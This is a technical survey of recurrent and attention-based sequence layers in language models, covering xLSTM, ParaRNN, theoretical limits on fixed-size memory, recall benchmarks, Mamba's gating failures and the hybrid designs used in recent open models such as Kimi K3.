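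There are reasons to be cautious about the size of xLSTM's lead. Hochreiter co-wrote the study, and some of the team work at NXAI, the company that hosts the xLSTM code. Both designs were trained with a recipe derived from xLSTM's. The transformer results did closely match an independent study on one measure. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.575, compared with 0.571 in the other study under similar conditions. Beck and colleagues measured loss but not task performance, so their results don't show whether xLSTM retrieves details from long texts as well as attention does.

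With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, a trained xLSTM produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. xLSTM then took the same time for each later token regardless of prompt length, while the transformer took longer per token with longer prompts.

### ParaRNN: a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

xLSTM avoids the LSTM's long chain of steps by making the recurrence linear. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, kept the recurrence nonlinear and still computed it in parallel. The Apple team treated the states at all $L$ positions as unknowns in one system of equations:

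$$h_t-f(h_{t-1},x_t)=0,\qquad t=1,\dots,L$$

They solved the system with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it by replacing the curved function $f$ with a straight-line approximation:

1. Guess every state at once, as if no token had any text before it: $h_t=f(0,x_t)$.
2. At every position, compute the error $r_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)-h_t$ and the Jacobian $J_t$, which gives the effect of a small change in the previous state on the new one.
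3. Find the corrections $\delta_t$ from $\delta_t=J_t\,\delta_{t-1}+r_t$. This is a linear recurrence, so the parallel scan can compute it.
4. Add the corrections to the states and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the state is a single number, $f(h,x)=\tanh(0.5h+x)$, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The table shows the guesses.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
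| After one correction | 0.762 | 0.363 | 0.838 |
| After two corrections | 0.762 | 0.363 | 0.828 |

The last row equals the result of running the network one token at a time. The first correction already changed $h_3$, because the scan passed on the change in $h_2$. That correction overshot slightly, and the second brought $h_3$ back to the right value.

In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it slower than an ordinary loop. For the networks in this study, three rounds were enough before and after training. Each round requires a scan, which takes 11 merging steps for 2,048 tokens, so the forward pass needs about 33 steps instead of 2,048. The backward pass is linear and needs only one scan. The Apple team measured speedups of up to 665 times over a simple loop.

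#### The simplified cells

Danieli and colleagues made the recurrent matrices diagonal because merging the steps with full matrices would take too much computation, as it does in linear recurrences. With diagonal matrices, each entry of the state depends on its own past and on the input, but not on the other entries, and only the feed-forward layers combine them. Danieli and colleagues applied this simplification to the LSTM and to the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler gated network from 2014, and called the results ParaLSTM and ParaGRU. The SRU had made much the same simplification in 2017.

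They replaced the attention in a modern transformer with these cells. From Mamba, they added a short causal convolution before the cell and a gated normalisation after it. All models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

| Weights | Training tokens (billions) | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
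|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 28.8 | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

These comparisons are at nearly equal FLOPs. In the largest transformer, comparing positions takes about 8% of the arithmetic at this context length. Interpolating between the sizes gives rough compute-equivalent gains: ParaLSTM would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match the transformer at 400 million weights, while the transformer would need about 1.7 times as much to match ParaLSTM at 7 billion. This trend is the opposite of the one Gundlach and colleagues found.

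The transformer's advantage in training speed had also shrunk. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for ParaGRU and 715 for ParaLSTM. With well-written code, these nonlinear recurrent networks took 18% to 38% longer per step than the transformer, whereas RNMT+ had needed twice the transformer's GPU time.

#### The transformer baseline

The recurrent models' lead at 7 billion weights may be due more to how the transformer was trained in this study than to recurrence itself. By the same rough interpolation, the transformer would need about 3.7 times as much compute to match Mamba2. Mixing positions with less arithmetic cannot explain so large a factor, because comparing positions takes only 8% of the arithmetic. The team tried only three learning rates and three levels of weight decay for each model. The training curves of ParaGRU and ParaLSTM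 were also smoother than those of the transformer and Mamba2, which may mean that the transformer's settings were not ideal at this size.

The transformer also lacked the short convolution that its three rivals had. Sieberling and colleagues found that adding fixed convolutions to the queries, keys and values of a 2-billion-weight transformer lowered its perplexity by 1.8%. The missing convolution might therefore account for close to half of ParaLSTM's 4.1% lead. The lead was uneven on other tests. On one that required choosing the right ending for a short passage, given ten worked examples, ParaGRU scored 65.9%, the transformer 63.0% and ParaLSTM 62.5%.

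Danieli and colleagues set out to show that classical recurrent networks could be competitive once they were trained in parallel, not that their networks were the best. Their results support this claim even if a better-tuned transformer would have outperformed them.

#### Synthetic tests

The team also trained single layers on artificial tasks with sequences of 100 tokens to isolate what each kind of mixer can do. The table gives the best accuracy from three runs.

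| Task | Transformer | Mamba2 | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones odd? | 53% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat the fifth token | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the value paired with a key | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Give the token that followed the last occurrence | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Do the same twice in a row | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The parity result agrees with the theory of parallel networks. The last three rows are less clear evidence for the recurrent cell, because Mamba2, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM all failed these tasks without the added convolution and other parts.

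The last two tasks also put the transformer at a disadvantage because they require an induction head, which normally takes two layers. With their short convolution, the other three models need only one layer, as did Olsson and colleagues' transformer with mixed keys. A transformer with a convolution would therefore probably have done much better.

### What held the old LSTM back

The smallest ParaLSTM used about $2.6\cdot10^{19}$ FLOPs, close to the 2017 compute level at which Gundlach and colleagues put the LSTM's deficit at a factor of 77, but its deficit was a factor of about 1.7. The two studies used different data and different transformers, and the Apple team's transformer may have been weak. But even if half that transformer's compute was wasted, the deficit would be only about 3.4. Most of the 77-fold gap must therefore come from something other than recurrence itself, or from extrapolating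 too far.

The design of the LSTM's cell is unlikely to explain why it trails the transformer. ParaLSTM came close to the transformer even though its cell is less capable than the original in one respect, since the entries of its state cannot influence each other within a layer. Greff and colleagues' earlier experiments with eight LSTM variants also suggested that the details of the cell matter little.

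The block probably explains much more. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had one layer, while the smallest ParaLSTM had 24 recurrent layers, alternating with feed-forward layers and joined by residual connections. In translation, Domhan closed about three-quarters of the gap by adding the transformer's other parts to an LSTM. It is unclear how much the short convolution contributes to ParaLSTM. Removing it from the language models, or adding it to the transformer as well, would help settle this.

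The training recipe also mattered. In Chen and colleagues' ablations, individual training methods improved a recurrent translator by 0.6 to 1.3 BLEU, and Gundlach and colleagues lowered the plain LSTM's loss by 0.6 by dropping an inherited setting. Neither result suggests that the recipe alone could produce a gap of 77, but a deep recurrent network with the wrong settings may not train at all.

This is good evidence that the transformer had workable rivals. Close relatives of most of ParaLSTM's parts existed by 2018: diagonal recurrence in the SRU, a short convolution in the QRNN, and feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalisation in the transformer itself. Newton's method was not essential, because the SRU's loop was already fast enough to run step by step. A team could have combined these parts then, but it is much harder to say whether it would have found the right settings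 without a strong transformer to imitate.

Of the candidate explanations, these experiments test memory size the least. For each entry of a layer's vector, ParaLSTM keeps two numbers, one in the cell and one in the output. A transformer of the same width and depth also stores two numbers per entry, a key and a value, but for every token. At 7 billion weights, ParaLSTM's whole memory is therefore as large as what the transformer stores for a single token, or 1/2,048 of what it stores for a full context, yet ParaLSTM had the lower perplexity.

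Perplexity averages over all tokens, however, and recent text is enough to predict many of them. A model could do slightly better on these tokens and much worse on the few that repeat a name or number from far back, and still have better perplexity overall. Kaplan and colleagues found where the LSTM did worse by measuring early and late tokens separately.

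## What a fixed-size memory costs a language model

A model with a low average loss, like ParaLSTM, can still be poor at recalling details from far back in the text. That weakness would matter to anyone who asked the model for a figure from an early page of a document.

### The counting limit

Suppose a recurrent network reads a text and then has to write it out again. After the last token, the state holds everything the network has kept of the text. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, and if the network always writes its most probable token, each value leads to exactly one output. The network can therefore reproduce at most $2^b$ different texts. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ texts of length $L$, so if all of them are equally likely,

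$$P(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every network with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many weights it has or how much it computes at each step.

A state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits, so the state can store about 1,050 such tokens. Beyond this limit, each additional token divides the best possible chance of recalling the whole sequence correctly by 50,000. That chance is at most 1.4% for 1,050 tokens and about one in 3.5 million for 1,051.

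Real text is easier to store because much of it is predictable. A model with a perplexity of 10 needs only $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits per token on average to record which token came next, so with ideal compression the same state could hold about 4,900 tokens. Compression saves least on the kind of detail that people look up, such as a phone number of ten random digits, which takes about 33 bits however predictable the surrounding text is.

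Newer recurrent models also have much larger states, because each head stores a matrix instead of the vector an LSTM stores. Mamba-2, from 2024, is one such linear recurrence, with gates that depend on the current token. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion weights at Nvidia. It has 56 layers of 128 heads, and each head keeps a matrix of 64 × 128 numbers. The whole state has 58.7 million numbers, or 940 million bits at 16 bits each. By the counting limit, this is enough for 52 million random tokens from the model's vocabulary of 256,000.

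No real model gets close to that. Stored items interfere with one another in Mamba-2, as they do in linear attention. When keys have 128 entries, each head can hold at most 128 keys that do not overlap.

### The memory that attention uses

Attention avoids the limit by storing more as the text gets longer. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a transformer with 8 billion weights, and each of its 32 layers stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of 4,096 numbers. The model therefore uses 262,144 numbers, or 4.2 million bits, to store a token that carries at most 18 bits of information. This keeps each token separate, and no later update overwrites it. After 224 tokens, the transformer is storing as much as the Mamba-2 model's entire state.

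In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one GPU to compare Pythia, a transformer with 1 billion weights, with a recurrent model they had derived from it. The table gives the memory for one text in mebibytes (MiB, about a million bytes) and the highest generation speed at any batch size they tested.

| Context (tokens) | Transformer's keys and values | Recurrent state | Transformer, tokens per second | Recurrent model, tokens per second |
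|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 MiB | 32 MiB | 1,313 | 860 |
| 2,000 | 256 MiB | 32 MiB | 746 | 856 |
| 4,000 | 512 MiB | 32 MiB | 361 | 849 |
| 8,000 | 1,024 MiB | 32 MiB | 190 | 848 |
| 16,000 | 2,048 MiB | 32 MiB | 100 | 850 |

The transformer was faster on short contexts. But at 16,000 tokens, it ran out of memory when handling more than four texts at once, and the recurrent model generated more than eight times as many tokens per second.

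### Theorems on copying and lookup

As a counterpart to the counting limit, Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a text by repeating one lookup. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same $n$ tokens in the original, and writes the token that comes next there. This fails only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random text of $L$ tokens, each drawn from $D$ possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. With 1,000 random letters, the bound is 8% for runs of five letters and 0.3% for runs of six.

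The construction uses a special position encoding in which some heads can attend only to the last few tokens. The width of its vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Its keys and values still grow with the text, but Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum memory any model needs to copy text.

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) shows that a recurrent network needs a state that grows with the text even to answer one question about it, rather than copy it all, if the question comes after the text. Suppose one computer runs the network over a text of $n$ tokens and sends only the final state to a second computer. The second computer then receives a question such as "What was token 17?" and runs the network to the end. Since the question could be about any position, the state must contain the answers to all $n$ possible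 questions, so its size in bits must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The same holds for associative recall, for completing a longer phrase from earlier in the text, and for checking whether a token occurred more than a given number of times. Writing out intermediate steps does not help, because the network writes them after it has compressed the text. A transformer of fixed size can do all four tasks if its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits. The theorem implies that the longest text from which a recurrent network can reliably retrieve information is proportional to the size of its state. Wen and colleagues stress that it does not rule out recall in recurrent networks.

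The limit also affects problems that do not look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph, given as a list of connections, is a tree (exactly one path joins any two nodes). Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba models to write out a search through graphs of 16 to 64 nodes, and accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could issue search queries over their own input, accuracy was almost perfect.

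*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* extends the analysis to lookups that depend on each other. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", and the "b" before that one was followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". A transformer can follow $k$ hops with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, because each additional layer can join two chains of hops into one twice as long. Trained transformers matched the formula on strings of 100 letters, learning up to 4 hops with four layers, 8 with five and 16 with six.

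To follow a chain of $k$ hops through a text of $N$ tokens, a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or a state whose size is of order $N/k^6$. Similar bounds hold for linear attention and windowed attention. The sixth power makes the bound weak in practice. For a million tokens and ten hops, $N/k^6$ is 1. A Mamba-2 with 56 layers also has enough layers for 56 hops, so the theorem does not rule out its following any chain of ordinary length.

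### Associative recall in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights to find out how much recall matters for predicting ordinary text. Apart from the transformers, most were gated convolutions, which combine filters as long as the text with gates that multiply entry by entry. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. For example, the second "Rice" could be a recall token in a text that mentions "Tim Rice" twice. Only 6.4% of tokens were recall tokens.

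The table shows perplexity for the models with about 360 million weights.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Long convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

Recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for the whole gap in average loss between the transformer and RWKV, which many researchers class as recurrent but the study rewrites as a gated convolution. RWKV's loss on these tokens was 0.66 higher than the transformer's, which added 0.042 to its average loss. The total gap was smaller, at 0.036, because RWKV was slightly better on the other tokens. Averaged over the gated convolutions, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on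 these tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

This surprised Arora and colleagues, because gated convolutions had solved earlier artificial recall tests perfectly. Those tests used a small vocabulary and had one question per text, always in the same place. A new test has several questions per text. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model might receive the letters A, C, F, E and B and have to answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Gated convolutions can learn this too, but unlike transformers, they need wider vectors as the text gets longer. A fixed filter moves every token by the same distance, so the model needs separate features for each possible distance to an answer.

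*Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, by Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, describes a more direct test of the cause. They replaced three layers of a simple gated convolution with 354 million weights with attention that was active only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, almost to the transformer's 9.44. With the same amount of attention at random positions, perplexity was 12.94. The benefit therefore came from attending where there was something to look up, not from the added computation.

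The filters in these results stay the same for every text, whereas Mamba's gates depend on the current token, so it can store information selectively. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) compares six kinds of sequence mixer, each trained with states of different sizes on the test with several questions. Within each kind, a larger state almost always gave better recall. Among the existing designs with small states, Mamba recalled the most for the size of its state. The paper also introduces Based, which combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over windows of about 64 tokens.

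The next table compares language models with 1.3 billion weights, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity, other tokens | 8.10 | 8.26 | 8.29 |
| Information extraction (FDA) | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Information extraction (SWDE) | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
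| Common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Mamba's perplexity was only 3% higher than the transformer's, and the two scored almost the same on common-sense questions, which have short prompts. But on one of the extraction tests, Mamba found less than a fifth as many answers as the transformer, a serious weakness that was not apparent from its perplexity.

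The loss figures also suggest that Mamba had weaknesses besides recall. If recall tokens again make up 6.4% of the text, they account for about a quarter of Mamba's excess loss, far less than the 82% for gated convolutions. The rest is spread thinly over the other tokens. All three models had little training by current standards, which may have affected them unequally.

### Copying strings and searching phone books

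Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they could get to work. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM did not learn to copy strings of that length.

They also trained models on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell to zero almost at once for Mamba and the LSTM. A transformer with the position encoding from the theorem was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Ordinary transformers got worse more gradually. Those with rotary position encoding, a common kind, lost much more accuracy than those with no position encoding.

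The transformer with the special encoding seemed to use the lookup from the theorem. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated runs of letters in the strings, its accuracy held up for runs of up to four letters and dropped for runs of five or more, as expected if the model finds its place by matching about five letters.

The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, trained on the same text. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity, but the smallest transformer copied passages of web text far more accurately than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words makes a passage harder to compress, and it reduced Mamba's accuracy more than the transformers'. The largest Mamba failed on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens. The smallest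 transformer was also better than the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries.

Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared larger models trained on more data. Their models had 8 billion weights and were trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, with the same data and settings for each design. The transformer looked up numbers with almost perfect accuracy in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right place, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Training Mamba-2 on three times as much text did not remove the problem.

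Another weakness did shrink with more training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the transformer scored 46.3% after 1.1 trillion tokens and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above guessing. When Waleffe and colleagues left the answer choices out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, the transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 scored 38.2%. Mamba-2 had learned the facts but could not match an answer in the prompt to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 trailed by 1.4 points on the standard exam.

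### Apple's conversion of a transformer into Mamba

When two models learn separately, differences in training can look like differences in memory. Moudgil and colleagues, a team at Apple, started from a finished transformer instead. They converted the Pythia model with 1 billion weights into a recurrent one in two stages:

1. They replaced the exponential in each attention layer with a product of learned functions, $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, which turns the layer into linear attention. They trained $\phi$ on 1 billion tokens so that every layer's output stayed close to the original, and kept all other weights fixed.
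2. They rewrote the linear attention as a Mamba-2 recurrence and added Mamba's decay, short convolution and output gate, set so that they had no effect at first. Then they trained everything except the token vectors on another 9 billion tokens.

The 10 billion tokens are about 3% of what the original model trained on. Both stages helped. Training a Mamba model directly to imitate the transformer left its perplexity above 100, and skipping only the first stage gave a perplexity of 15.74.

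| Test | Transformer | Converted model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.86 | 14.01 |
| Last word of a passage (Lambada) | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Science questions, easy (ARC-Easy) | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| Science questions, hard (ARC-Challenge) | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 22.1% | 23.2% |

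Perplexity rose by about 1%, but the score on Lambada fell by more than a fifth. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this drop to weaker recall, because the missing word appears earlier in the passage in about 80% of Lambada examples. With more training, the score rose slowly, from 30.9% after 3 billion tokens to 32.7% after 10 billion.

The close match in perplexity probably makes the converted model look better than it is. Moudgil and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text from the collection used for the conversion, while the original transformer had trained on a broader one. The comparison would be fairer if the transformer were also trained further on the conversion text. The other gaps are also harder to interpret. The BoolQ score varied between 53.5% and 61.5% depending on how the team divided the tokens between the stages, so a five-point difference on that test means little.

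On Lambada, the converted model retrieved less from its memory than the original transformer did, even though its memory was at least as large. Its recurrent state takes up 32 MiB, as much as the transformer's keys and values for 256 tokens, and a Lambada passage is only a few sentences long.

### Failures far below the limit

Nvidia's Mamba-2 began to fail on phone books of about 500 tokens, which carry at most 9,000 bits, even though its state has room for about 100,000 times as many. The random strings of 300 letters carry 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers. The limit on how many bits a state can hold therefore doesn't explain either failure.

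If the name comes before the phone book, a model has to keep only one number, or 33 bits. Jelassi and colleagues trained small recurrent models on this kind of task, giving them the search key first and strings of at most 30 tokens, and accuracy stayed perfect on longer strings. But Nvidia's large Mamba models, which had no special training for the task, did only somewhat better with the name first, and their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

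Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, looked for the cause inside the same Mamba-2 model and inside a Mamba-2 model for programming. In simplified form, each head updates its state by

$$h_t=e^{-\Delta_t a}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t$$

where $a$ is a positive learned number, $x_t$ is the current input and $B_t$ acts as its key. The gate $\Delta_t$ controls both writing and forgetting. If it is large, the head stores the current token and erases much of the old state. If it is small, the head mostly ignores the token. To answer correctly, the gates should be large for the ten digits of the requested number and small for everything after them.

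When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the accuracy of Nvidia's model on long phone books more than doubled. They then inserted the gate values that the ten digits had received in the marked book into a run on the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked book, and inserting the unmarked values into the marked run lowered it again. Multiplying the ten gates by a constant made the model almost perfect. The state therefore had enough room and the gates could control it, but the model set them to the wrong values.

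The problem seems to be that the gates get the information they need too late. Each gate depends only on the current token's vector in that layer. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from this vector whether an entry was the requested one. The classifiers could do this after one or two layers with the marker, but without it the information took nearly ten layers to build up, and the gates reflected it only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already processed it. Attention instead uses a later token's query to choose which entries to read, when the model already has the question.

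Training also affects how well recurrent models recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that recurrent models learned recall and copying only within a very narrow range of learning rates, while transformers tolerated a wide range. An experiment that tries only a few settings can therefore make a recurrent design look incapable when it is only hard to train. With good settings, a one-layer Mamba learned recall, which a one-layer transformer could not do. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear recurrent layers learn recall beyond a few hundred tokens far more slowly than attention does.

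Whether the gap is one of principle or of memory size depends on the length of the text. For any fixed state, there is a length beyond which no design or training can make recall reliable. For Nvidia's Mamba-2, the counting limit implies a length of tens of millions of random tokens, but mistakes start at 500. At the lengths in these tests, the gap comes mostly from poor use of the available memory. Arora and colleagues' tests with different state sizes showed that size still matters, probably because stored items interfere less in a larger matrix.

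The theorems require memory that grows with the text, which designs other than softmax attention could also provide. *KDA+* (2026) lists three approaches: wider states, states that grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and memory outside the network. Logarithmic growth delays the limit but does not remove it, because reliable recall of arbitrary text needs linear growth. *KDA+* addresses a separate weakness, the numerical errors that build up as a state passes through many updates. Its update rule is guaranteed never to amplify old contents.

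### How much attention restores recall

Wen and colleagues proved that adding one transformer layer to the end of a linear recurrent network is enough to let it solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided it may write out intermediate steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

Waleffe and colleagues tested the idea at full size with a hybrid of 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the hybrid averaged 55.8% on 12 standard tests, compared with 54.7% for pure Mamba-2 and 53.2% for the transformer. It beat the transformer on all 12. A version trained further on long texts found phone numbers without error in books of more than 150,000 tokens, but the long-context versions had trouble with three tests that required combining information from several documents.

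This hybrid's memory still grows with the text, but it is much smaller than the transformer's. The hybrid has an eighth as many attention layers, and groups of four heads share keys and values, so it stores 8,192 numbers per token instead of 262,144. For 128,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, that is about 2 gigabytes instead of 67.

Average loss is a poor guide to how many attention layers a hybrid needs. In hybrids with 130 million weights, Waleffe and colleagues found the lowest loss when about 8% of the layers were attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion weights, built from six kinds of linear layer in different proportions. The proportion of attention layers hardly affected general language modelling, but more attention layers markedly improved recall, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers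 per attention layer. The study recommends three to six linear layers per attention layer, and Nvidia's hybrid has six. The linear layers that performed best on their own were not always the best in a hybrid.

The recurrent layers in a hybrid also contribute to the lookup. According to *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), long-range recall depends disproportionately on a small set of attention layers, and recurrent layers can replace most of the other attention layers with little loss. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that before attention retrieves anything, early linear recurrent layers encode which token is at each position, and other linear recurrent layers compute the query that attention uses to search the text.

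*Physics of Language Models* proposes a similar division of labour, in which linear layers handle stored knowledge and very short contexts, and attention handles recall beyond a few hundred tokens. It predicts that hybrids will need some attention until recall inside linear layers improves. It argues that even with much longer training, linear layers could probably replace attention only over windows of a few thousand tokens, not over contexts of a million.

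## Which layers builders of large models use now

In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 published releases by their layers and found a growing share of hybrids, which combine different kinds of layer. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to late September. They defined hybrids broadly, including models that alternate full attention with attention to nearby tokens. They also picked the releases by hand, so the shares don't describe the market.

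Of 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that scored near the top of a general ranking in September 2026, five contain recurrent layers. Those five come from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. None of the 11 is purely recurrent, and none uses dilated convolutions as a main way to combine information across tokens. All 11 store information about individual earlier tokens and retrieve it by content.

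### Layers in recent open models

The table covers models from that list and a few others. In a full attention layer, each token can attend to every earlier token.

| Model | Released | Full attention layers | Other layers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 1 in 8 | Linear attention | Cheaper long contexts |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | All | None | Hybrids were weaker at hard reasoning |
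| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 1 in 4 | Kimi Delta Attention | Better results and efficiency |
| Qwen3.5 and most of Qwen3.8 | 2026 | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet | Efficiency on long contexts |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet | Learns more per token |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 3 of 60 | Sparse attention | Cost of long tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 24 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention | Efficient scaling |
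| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | None | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse attention | Less computation |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 10 of 70 | Attention to nearby tokens | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | None listed | Compressed sparse attention, attention to nearby tokens | |
| K2-Horizon (375 billion weights) | September 2026 | All 61 | None | Keeps the established design |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | 1 in 4 | Kimi Delta Attention | Stored keys and values grow with the text |

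Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with a decay that fades old contents, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) refines that decay. Kimi's and Qwen's model cards also list the layer counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines Mamba and transformer layers, according to the title of its report as cited in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026).

Most of the reasons builders give for using recurrent layers concern efficiency. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, which announced the forerunner of Qwen3.5, states that the aim is to make training and inference more efficient with long contexts and large models. *Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the main exception. It argues that recurrent layers let a model perform computations a transformer cannot, such as tracking a changing state.

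State tracking does not seem to have been a priority for the developers of Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5. DeltaNet layers can solve parity only if their update strength can exceed 1. Olmo Hybrid allows this, but the other three models do not. Their developers would probably have allowed it too if they had chosen recurrence for state tracking.

### One block of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 repeats a block of three KDA layers followed by one attention layer 23 times, and adds one more attention layer at the end. A feed-forward layer follows each of the 93 layers. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the design from the published code. Each KDA layer has 96 heads, and each head carries a matrix $S$ of 128 × 128 numbers from token to token. For each new token, a block works as follows:

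1. The first KDA layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and passes each through a convolution of width 4.
2. Each head fades its old contents. It has a separate rate for each of the key's 128 entries, and it computes these rates $\alpha_t$ from the current token: $\tilde S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)$.
3. The head retrieves what the matrix holds under the new key and corrects it towards the new value: $S_t=\tilde S_t+\beta_t(v_t-\tilde S_t k_t)\,k_t^{T}$.
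4. The head's output is $S_t q_t$. Two more KDA layers repeat steps 1 to 4 with their own weights.
5. The attention layer then looks up earlier tokens, as in an ordinary transformer.

As an example of steps 2 and 3, suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers and $S$ is (5, 2). With rates of 1 and 0.5, $S$ fades to (5, 1). The new token has the key (1, 0), the value 8 and a correction strength of 0.5. $S$ returns 5 for this key, which is 3 too low, so the head adds half of 3 to the first entry and $S$ becomes (6.5, 1). Gated DeltaNet has to fade both entries at the same rate.

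The decay also gives recent tokens more weight than old ones, so K3's attention layers don't need a position encoding. In training, the software processes tokens in groups of 16, using matrix multiplications, and updates the state once per group. A million-token text therefore needs 62,500 sequential steps per layer instead of a million.

### Memory saved by attention in one layer of four

Suppose an attention layer stores $c$ bytes per token and a recurrent layer has a state of $s$ bytes. For a text of $n$ tokens, the memory of four attention layers, divided by that of one attention layer and three recurrent ones, is

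$$\frac{4cn}{cn+3s}$$

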